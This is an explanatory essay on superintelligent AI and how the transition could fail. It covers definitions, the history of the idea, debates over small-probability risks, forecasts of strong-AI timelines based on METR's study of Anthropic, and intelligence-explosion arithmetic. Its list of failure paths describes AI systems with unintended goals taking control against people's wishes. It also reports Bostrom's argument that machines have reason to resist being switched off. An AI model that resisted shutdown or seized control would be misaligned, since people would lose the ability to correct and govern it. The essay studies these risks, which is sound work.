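# Superintelligent AI and a rapid wave of new technologies: the main ways the transition could fail

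## What the argument says

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Nobody has built it yet. Since the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians, novelists, philosophers and engineers have argued that such machines, or the general speeding-up of technology that would come with them, could change the world faster than people can adjust to it. They disagree about a good deal, including which disaster to fear most, but most of them would accept something like this:

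1. Strong AI, meaning AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, is possible.
2. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but it may well arrive within about five to fifty years.
3. It would speed up research, and so bring many other powerful technologies with it in a short time.
4. Several quite different disasters could follow.
5. No existing institution can handle them at that speed.
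6. So preparation is worth its cost now, before anyone knows the date.

*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives a list similar to this one. It describes how automating valuable work could rapidly transform society and create several dangers at once. The same change drives these dangers. AI systems are more likely to succeed in pushing people aside once people have put them in crucial jobs, and a malicious group can do more harm if automated research produces weapons faster than protections.

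80,000 Hours also states a premise that the six steps leave out, that work on these problems is tractable (effort makes a difference) and neglected (few people do it; the charity counts a few thousand). The conclusion requires at least that the work be tractable, because there is no reason to spend money on reducing a danger that nobody can reduce.

### Definitions

Many writers call strong AI artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they define it differently. 80,000 Hours would count a system that competes with people on only the most economically valuable cognitive tasks. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) requires a system that can rapidly learn to match an intelligent person at nearly all intellectual tasks. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive may therefore be predicting different systems. Nielsen defines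 superintelligence as performance far above the human level, except on tasks where people are already near the ceiling. The exception is sensible because no machine could far outperform people at noughts and crosses, for example.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, whether or not their intentions are good. Nielsen stresses that a perfectly obedient superintelligence serving a doomsday cult would be aligned and could do enormous damage. On this view, the danger depends on how much power the machine gives to an operator or to itself. Ruling out a machine rebellion would therefore still leave several other possible disasters.

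An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Terrible events from which people recover, such as a depression or a war, do not qualify. A failure path, which some writers call a trap, is a sequence of events by which the transition to superintelligence ends in lasting catastrophe.

The default outcome is what happens if nobody makes a special effort to change course. This term is more confusing than the others because in ordinary speech "default" also suggests "likely". Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) wrote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that there are reasonable arguments for expecting AI systems to take over as the "default" outcome, without concerted efforts to prevent it. A reader, Greg Colbourn, concluded from this that takeover overwhelms every other problem in the paper. Fin Moorhouse replied that the word describes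 what to expect if nobody responds, but granted that it also implies some overall plausibility, perhaps 5% or more. Nobody would call death the default outcome of a road trip, even though a driver who never steered out of oncoming traffic would die.

A line of probability keeps the two senses apart. Write C for catastrophe and E for an adequate effort to prevent it:

P(C) = P(C | no E) × P(no E) + P(C | E) × P(E)

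In the strict sense, calling catastrophe the default is a claim only about P(C | no E), the chance of catastrophe if people don't make the effort. To use invented numbers, if that chance were 80%, the chance with the effort were 5%, and the chance that people make the effort were 75%, then the overall chance of catastrophe would be 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75, or about 24%. Someone with these beliefs can say that catastrophe is the default outcome and also that it probably will not happen. The Singularity Institute, an early research organisation in the field, justified its existence in the same way, saying that there would be no point in trying to intervene if the outcome were fixed in advance.

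### Why a date and a high probability are unnecessary

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026) reduces the case to the minimum that a doubter would have to accept. He holds that superintelligence is a matter of time, since nothing in principle rules it out and nobody should count on politics to stop it. He argues that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it comes within five years. Nor can anyone be confident that humanity would long survive it. Even if progress is slow and smooth, people could gradually lose control of their own affairs. He adds the principle that people should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment, and he considers a 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive credible enough. He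 concludes that AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautionary measures, but he leaves open which measures.

The only forecast in this argument is that the technology could arrive in the near future. The probability of disaster can be low too. The 1% is the chance that the technology arrives. If disaster then follows in one case out of ten, which is also an invented figure, the combined chance is one in a thousand. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone dies amounts to eight million expected deaths, and a programme that removed a hundredth of that risk would save 80,000 lives in expectation. That is a good return on a fairly large budget, assuming the programme works.

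Not knowing the date is no reason to expect a good outcome, though people sometimes offer it as reassurance. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander mocks the inference from "we have no idea how this will go" to "it will be fine". But uncertainty is an equally poor reason to expect a bad outcome, so Chappell still needs a positive reason for his 1%.

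One commenter on the post, fergusq, argued that any given decade has far less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligence. Fergusq said that present language models lack abilities superintelligence would need, such as working out what they cannot do and then efficiently learning it, so progress with them is no evidence that superintelligence is near. Fergusq also cited Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do, a century before anyone built a general-purpose electronic one. Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade of startling progress and worried experts than in a decade picked at random, and that Lovelace should have given continued rapid progress a small chance while betting heavily against it. Fergusq accepted the point about Lovelace but still held that superintelligence would need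 something entirely different from current technology. Putting the chance far below 1% on that basis requires great confidence about a question on which well-informed people disagree.

Fergusq's other objection is harder to dismiss. The commenter wrote that even at a 1% probability, safety work is intractable because nobody can study the safety of a technology that does not exist. Chappell replied that he did not know enough about safety research to comment. His principle gives people a reason to investigate whether anything helps, but it does not show that any particular safety programme deserves its funding.

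### Does the argument prove too much?

The most serious objection is to the form of the reasoning. If a small chance of a vast harm is enough to demand action, then a sufficiently vast harm can justify anything, however weak the evidence for it. *The Black Hole Challenge* (Munthe, 2019) applies this objection to resources. Because people have virtually unlimited reasons to investigate existential risks further, they seem to be required to abandon every other project and commit all their time and money to each such scenario. There are many scenarios, and nobody can commit everything to each of them, so something is wrong with the reasoning.

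Chappell replies in his earlier essay *X-Risk Agnosticism* that the probabilities involved are not tiny. He thinks that anything from 0.1% to 5% is a reasonable estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes this century, and leans towards 1%. People routinely take precautions against risks of ordinary size. A given nuclear reactor has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophic failure in a person's lifetime, but people who live nearby still want it to have safety engineers. People also wear seatbelts although they are unlikely to die in a car crash, and they don't justify this by multiplying a tiny probability by an astronomical stake. Chappell adds that the case doesn't depend on trillions of future people. He cites Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman, who argue that reducing existential risk passes a cost-benefit test based on the interests of people already alive.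 He also denies that these risks should absorb all our resources. He considers it fanatical to spend 99.9% of the world's resources on them, though he thinks 0.001% would be imprudently little.

This reply works if the probabilities really are of ordinary size, but the case for that is weaker than it looks. Chappell calls his figures "basically made-up numbers". He reaches them by spreading his confidence over several ways of estimating the risk, including gloomy ones that he cannot rule out. A critic can ask what other claims the same method would require us to take seriously. Yarrow Bouchard, commenting on *The Basic Argument*, asked whether everyone should then give Hinduism at least a 1% chance of being true, since more than a billion people believe it and the stakes are also very large. David Mathers answered that strong AI breaks no known law of physics, and that rich and technically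 accomplished companies are trying to build it. Those are decent grounds for excluding supernatural and idly imagined claims, but Chappell's figures are still guesses.

People who think the risk is low enough can still reject the conclusion. Another commenter guessed that the chance of human extinction in the next ten years is one in ten million. Over a century, that is roughly one in a million if the danger stays level, or one in a hundred thousand if it grows tenfold. Chappell says the case for spending would no longer hold at a risk of about one in a million. The dispute is then over whether anyone could know that the risk is so small.

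The philosopher David Thorstad objects from the opposite side in *High risk, low reward*. He argues that a high risk of extinction makes reducing that risk less important, rather than astronomically important as many people think, because a civilisation that keeps running high risks will not last long anyway. In the simplest model, each century is worth v and carries the same risk r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, counting the current century and all the later ones that people can expect. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r = f × v, which can never exceed the value of a single century. Chappell replies that the danger may be temporary, since people might spread among the stars, or well-aligned AI might make defence easier than attack. Both possibilities are speculative. But Thorstad's result does little to weaken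 a case based on present people, because the value of one century includes the lives of everyone now alive.

So the defensible conclusion is modest. The risk justifies some serious preparation, in proportion to its size. 80,000 Hours goes much further and ranks the challenges of advanced AI as the most pressing problems facing humanity, which requires comparing them with every other problem. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, took a position between these two in 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He supported growing the field of AI safety, but wanted much better analysis of the arguments before telling people to drop other good work for it.

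### Where the idea came from

The oldest part of the argument comes from *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay by the mathematician John von Neumann published in *Fortune* in June 1955. It discussed nuclear power, automation and control of the climate rather than intelligent machines. Von Neumann thought earlier industrial growth had been tolerable because it could spread into new territory and larger political units. Now its effects were global, and there was no room left to expand. He argued that banning dangerous inventions would not help, because harmful techniques are so closely related to useful ones that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". A ban would also reward whoever broke it, and an authority strong enough to enforce it worldwide could exist only if nations had already settled their disputes. The only remedy he offered was "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

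I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Later discussions of alignment grow out of that condition.

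The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge joined the two lines of thought in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Von Neumann had spoken of a "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before, but Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was greater-than-human intelligence. He also argued that competition between people made it unavoidable, and that all they could do was set the initial conditions well.

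The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the terms used to discuss this worry. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) defined existential risk as a category and included badly programmed superintelligence in it, alongside nuclear war, engineered disease and permanent tyranny. It also observed that people cannot learn to handle such risks by trial and error, because they may not be able to recover from the first error. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives a machine reason to acquire resources and resist being switched off. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book and found it markedly clearer and more rigorous than earlier work.

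In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, brought attention back to institutions. He treated AI and synthetic biology as one wave of cheap, fast-spreading technologies that weaken the governments that would have to contain them. He also stressed that failing to contain the wave risks catastrophe, while the surveillance needed to contain it could produce a dystopia.

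These writers have a poor record on dates. Von Neumann expected intervention in the climate within a few decades, Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000, and Vinge predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. Their record is a reason to trust the next confident date less. The argument still holds, because it depends on our being unable to rule out an early arrival of superintelligent AI.

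### Six failure paths

- AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended could take control of the world against people's wishes.
- A small group could use AI to seize power illegitimately, without needing the cooperation of the soldiers and officials on whom rulers have always depended.
- Researchers, or their machines, could discover cheap means of mass destruction before anyone has a defence.
- Rival states, above all the United States and China, could neglect safety or go to war because each fears that the other will get there first.
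- People could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state little by little, as AI replaces them in each.
- Governments could hold superintelligence back too long, at the price of lives that it would have saved and of longer exposure to other dangers.

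## How soon strong AI could arrive

Some forecasters are much more specific than a range of five to fifty years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, regularly publishes its predicted dates, the reasoning behind them and grades for its earlier predictions. Between April 2025 and November 2026, its members moved their dates later, then earlier, then much earlier.

### Three milestones

The group forecasts three different things:

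- An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is the equivalent for research. A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

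Only TED-AI qualifies as strong AI, since a SAR might be superb at designing AI but useless at running a hospital. TED-AI somewhat exceeds the requirement, because strong AI has to match skilled people rather than the best experts.

### A scenario and its grades

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how AI might go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, and many readers took the title as a prediction. The team thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians (the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have happened) were later, because progress could be delayed by decades but could come at most a year or two early. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication, and other members of the team expected the intelligence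 explosion in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

Ten months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of events with the scenario's in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They put progress on the quantitative predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July 2026 at about 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

The average covers very uneven results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue came to about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The estimated speed-up that AI gives to AI research was well behind the prediction, mainly because the authors decided that their starting estimate had been too high. The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on the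 choice of average. Weighting every prediction equally would have given 75% in February, but they thought that was a worse indicator and used the lower figure.

These grades help explain why the dates had moved later. At 65% of the predicted pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so they placed the transition between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At the time, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder was late 2029, and Eli Lifland's was early 2032.

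In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the two medians earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030. They relied mostly on the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo now thought that it doubled every four months rather than every five and a half. He was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6, a new model from the AI company Anthropic, to cut the time horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, lowering this requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months, but the requirement is a guess about a threshold that nobody has observed.

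The group recognised the problem. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and added methods based on company revenue and on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simple version of the uplift method, the quantity (uplift − 1) grows exponentially:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

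Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That gives a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, until May 2028. But he considered a present uplift as low as 1.04 barely possible, and that would make the wait about 44 months, until spring 2030. After weighing everything, Kokotajlo put his median for an Automated Coder at November 2027, Brendan Halstead at January 2029 and Lifland at January 2030.

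### METR's study of Anthropic

Less than three months later, all of them had shorter forecasts again. The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

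*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a published measurement based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the acceleration is an illusion. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

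Progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, close to the start of METR's baseline period. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and heavier use of reinforcement learning. So Anthropic may have doubled a pace that was already fast, but the earlier jump shows that a couple of new methods can have an effect of this size.

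METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the new acceleration comes from AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the change. METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted these estimates into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. A rough calculation gives the same number. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI adds 0.72, which alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The result depends heavily on both inputs. If the overall speed-up is 1.4, the estimate that includes other companies' models, and AI accounts for half the increase, the same calculation gives only 1.2.

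A 1.7x speed-up in overall progress would be much more impressive than staff who work 1.7 times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why, using a round figure of two for the overall speed-up:

1. AI capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra allows a factor of two to three.
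2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computers on which to run experiments. If both matter equally, the speed of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experimental compute). To go k times faster on the same computers, a company needs k² times the labour, which here means four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace requires still more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount.

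Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, notes that Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about twelve times in informal polls. The match is less reassuring than it looks, because the staff answered by emoji on Slack.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions, but it warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the unreleased internal models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Someone who looks only at public models can still argue for that view.

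### From a speed-up to a date

The November update used several methods to estimate a date for a SAR from these figures. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing experiments worth running.

| Method | What it assumes | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift | The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
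| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation follows its trend | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each further point of capability adds a larger speed-up than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Improvements in software alone are enough to set off an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | The group's existing model is right, and its only relevant runs are those with a 1.7x speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

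All the authors forecast that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. This was a big change for Lifland, who in August had thought 2030 about right for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than six separate forecasts would be. Most of the methods rely on data from one company over roughly one year, so a mistake in those data would shift several dates together. The earliest date also comes from the most doubtful procedure. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Filtering discards the runs without that speed-up, more than 96% of them, and takes the date from the rest. This is correct if the model was sound and events took an unlikely course, but if the model was wrong, there is no particular reason to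 trust its fastest runs. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model without reaching a firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

All of this assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group was vague about this until August, when it decided that its forecasts would describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its members are also campaigning for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they succeed, a SAR may well not arrive in 2027, and the forecast will not have been tested.

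### The case for later dates

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind within weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he makes a good case against the new dates.

Part of that case concerns the computers used for experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the main explanation, but not experimental compute. A company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computers, and Anthropic has probably done so. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If experimental compute grew to twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he calculates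 that accounting for the extra experimental compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

Although progress has doubled either way, the cause matters for the forecast. A speed-up from extra machines lasts only as long as a company can keep buying them faster than before, whereas a speed-up from AI could grow as the AI improves. One could still hold AI responsible for the extra machines if its usefulness persuaded the company to buy them, but the resulting speed-up would have the same limit.

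Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers anywhere near twelve times faster. In Greenblatt's formula, even the factor of seven that Tadepalli used in his earlier analysis would make up for losing 91% of the experimental compute, and he suspects that few Anthropic researchers would accept that trade. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute to use frontier AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. That implies a labour speed-up of about 1.3 times and an overall acceleration of only 1.10 to 1.12 times.

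This is probably too low as a measure of AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 is itself a useful assistant. Tadepalli agrees that the true figure is higher, though not by much. Other evidence supports his suspicion of self-reports. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that participants' median estimates were that AI tools made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. In April, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that even a true fourfold speed-up was very unlikely.

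Google DeepMind caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI in public releases in the autumn of 2026. If better internal AI now decides who leads, those two should be pulling away from a company with weaker internal models. Tadepalli admits that DeepMind may still be behind internally, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

His most important objection concerns the step from a SAR to TED-AI. METR studied how fast one company improves its models on well-specified tasks. That study provides no evidence about whether a SAR could soon produce an AI that also excels at law, management or laboratory science, where data may be slow to collect and success hard to score. The group's model treats this step as one more research problem. The 35–65% figure for TED-AI depends on that assumption, and people who already doubted it have no new reason to accept it.

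These objections make strong AI in 2027 less likely without making a wait of decades likely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks some people are overreacting, still puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at slightly under one half. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that if there is no slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

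### What experts expected

Researchers as a group used to give much later dates. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who on aggregate gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The respondents answered before both of the accelerations described above, so the survey is a useful record of opinion in 2023 but not of what experts think now.

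The grading by Lifland and Kokotajlo mentions a more recent survey, in which forecasters predicted AI progress over 2025. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 81%, but they also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that most had underestimated it. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest behind. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what the leaders promised within six months usually took six to eighteen.

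Eighteen months of results make it hard to dismiss early dates for strong AI as company hype, which was a reasonable suspicion a few years ago, but they cannot settle a forecast about 2047.

### What is left of "five to fifty years"

Counted from December 2026, five to fifty years means 2031 to 2076. The lower bound is out of date. A group with published methods and a decent record gives roughly even odds of TED-AI by the end of 2027, and its better critics dispute those odds but haven't shown that such an early arrival is impossible. "One to fifty years" would better describe the range nobody can rule out. Chappell's minimal argument required only a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, which now looks very cautious.

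The late end of the forecasts has moved less. In August, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. Halstead gave the same chance that it would come after January 2050. Both have shortened their forecasts since, and the chance of a very long wait has surely fallen. A long wait is still possible, because its possible causes are different from what METR measured. Investment could fall sharply, AI could remain bad at work that nobody knows how to score, or governments could forbid the next stage of development. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that politics and economics increasingly determine what happens with AI, and that forecasters who were right about the technology have been much worse at predicting politics and economics.

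So a wide range of dates can still be reasonable, as long as the probability isn't spread evenly across it. Someone can put more than half of the probability on the next five years and still keep a tenth for the second half of the century. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it fails when strong AI doesn't arrive that year.

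## Why many technologies could arrive at once

Whenever strong AI arrives, it could do research. That might speed up work on medicines, materials, weapons and computers at the same time, whereas a machine that could only drive lorries would change one industry. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more likely than not that AI capable of research would make a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, unless people agree to slow down. For comparison, the century from 1925 to 2025 produced penicillin, the atomic bomb, the transistor, the contraceptive pill and the internet.

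### Counting research effort

Their estimate is about total research effort, by people and machines together. They measure the machines' part by asking how many human researchers, working remotely, would make an equal contribution. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The effort that AI could supply grows much faster, for two reasons:

1. Running a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (fragments of words) from its model GPT-3.5. Less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold fall. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the usual rate at about tenfold a year.
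2. Companies keep adding computers to run the models on. This computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year.

Multiplying the two gives 25-fold growth a year in AI's contribution to research. That makes little difference to science while the contribution is small, but a large one if AI reaches parity, the point at which it contributes as much as all human researchers combined. If each side contributes 1 at parity, the total is 2. A year later people contribute 1.04 and AI contributes 25, so the total is about 26, or thirteen times what it was, whereas without AI it would have grown by 4%.

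Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider a cautious case, in which training runs cannot get any bigger, AI does not improve itself faster and faster, and the other trends slow down. In that case, AI research effort grows only fivefold a year. Starting from parity, the total is about 6 after one year and about 26 after two, so the slower trend reaches the same level just one year later.

The tenfold figure is unreliable because part of the fall in prices comes from better hardware, which the growth in computing power already includes. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an estimate that removes the hardware improvements. It tracks the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, and shows roughly a threefold improvement a year. Pooling this estimate with three others gives 2.5-fold. At 2.5-fold, AI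 research effort would grow about sixfold a year, close to the cautious case, rather than 25-fold. However, both calculations count only additional copies of the same model, and developers can also use their gains to run smarter models.

AI research effort might catch up with human research effort abruptly. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI could simulate about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day and that a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of human researchers worldwide at about ten million. So if a model became as good as an expert and cost no more to run than today's models, one company's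 computers could rival the entire profession. The company would have to stop serving its customers to do this, and the first expert-level models may well cost more to run.

### From effort to discoveries

Thirteen times the effort would produce fewer than thirteen times as many discoveries. Researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work (economists call this "stepping on toes"). They also make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more effort ("fishing out"). Allowing for both effects, Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require total effort to grow at least 600-fold over the ten years, or roughly double every year.

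A simple sum gives a similar answer. Suppose progress depends only on the total amount of research done. If effort grows by 4% a year, a century of research adds up to about 1,240 times the current annual effort. If effort instead doubles every year, ten years of research add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512, or 1,023 times.

Even in the cautious case, research effort grows about ten-million-fold in a decade, which in their model equals more than three hundred years of progress. Because research also needs laboratories and experiments, they assume that AI would have to supply ten times as much thinking to compensate, for a total increase of 10,000-fold over the decade. That still requires growth of only 2.5-fold a year.

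This allowance is the weakest step in the calculation, because it depends on better thinking replacing missing experiments, which is not always possible. For example, no amount of thought will show whether a new drug damages the liver after three years of use. If a field needs both ideas and experiments, and the experiments cannot go any faster, extra ideas beyond some point add almost nothing to progress.

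Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. It could also reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and direct people to run many more experiments in parallel. These are good reasons to expect laboratory science to speed up a lot, though not by any particular factor.

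### Fast fields and slow fields

The speed-up would therefore be uneven. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect it to be greatest in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller in particle physics and drug development. Much of the difference comes from how quickly a researcher can check an answer. Chan and colleagues point out that in mathematics and programming, a model can learn from its own attempts at a problem because it finds out at once which ones succeeded. In biology, the feedback is often slow, noisy or expensive.

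Some parts of biological research move much faster than others. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which Moorhouse and MacAskill say would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years in the laboratory. But a protein's structure is only a starting point for making a drug. Researchers still have to make the molecule, test it in cells and animals, and then wait to see how it affects people.

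Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that overall progress is an average, so their estimate could hold even if some fields moved slowly. The world could make a century's worth of progress with none in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and simulation moved fast enough. The arithmetic is correct, but it weakens the comparison with 1925 to 2025, because people had to build and test most of the inventions on that list. A decade that produced a hundred years' worth of theorems and no new medicines might be less disruptive. It would not necessarily be safe, because someone could use a new way to break a cipher, for example, without manufacturing anything.

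Physical industry could speed up later. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe an "industrial explosion" in which robots build the factories, power plants and computer chips needed to make more robots. They judged general-purpose robots in 2025 to be very clumsy, so they expect a gradual start, with people doing much of the building under AI direction. Robots should get cheaper as companies make more of them, as solar panels did. The price of solar power per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, or about seventeen doublings in roughly fifty years. An industrial explosion would need much faster doublings, and there is little evidence on how fast robots could build robots.

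### AI that improves AI

AI research is one of the fast fields because researchers do most of it on computers and have many clear measures of success, and because AI companies know this work better than any other kind. It is also the field where progress produces more researchers, in the form of AI systems. This feedback loop is Good's intelligence explosion. Most recent work on it concerns software, because a company can use a better program immediately, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture.

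The loop need not speed up. A first generation of AI researchers might find ways to double the performance of the next, which might then find only a 1.5-fold improvement, and so on until progress fades. What happens depends on a number called the returns to research, r, which says how many times software quality doubles for each doubling of the total research that has gone into it. Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation:

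growth in A per unit of time = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. A higher λ means that extra researchers add more, and a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Once AI does all the research, better software supplies proportionally more labour, so E grows in step with A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and r is λ/β:

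- If r is above 1, each improvement more than pays for the next, and progress speeds up.
- If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady percentage rate.
- If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

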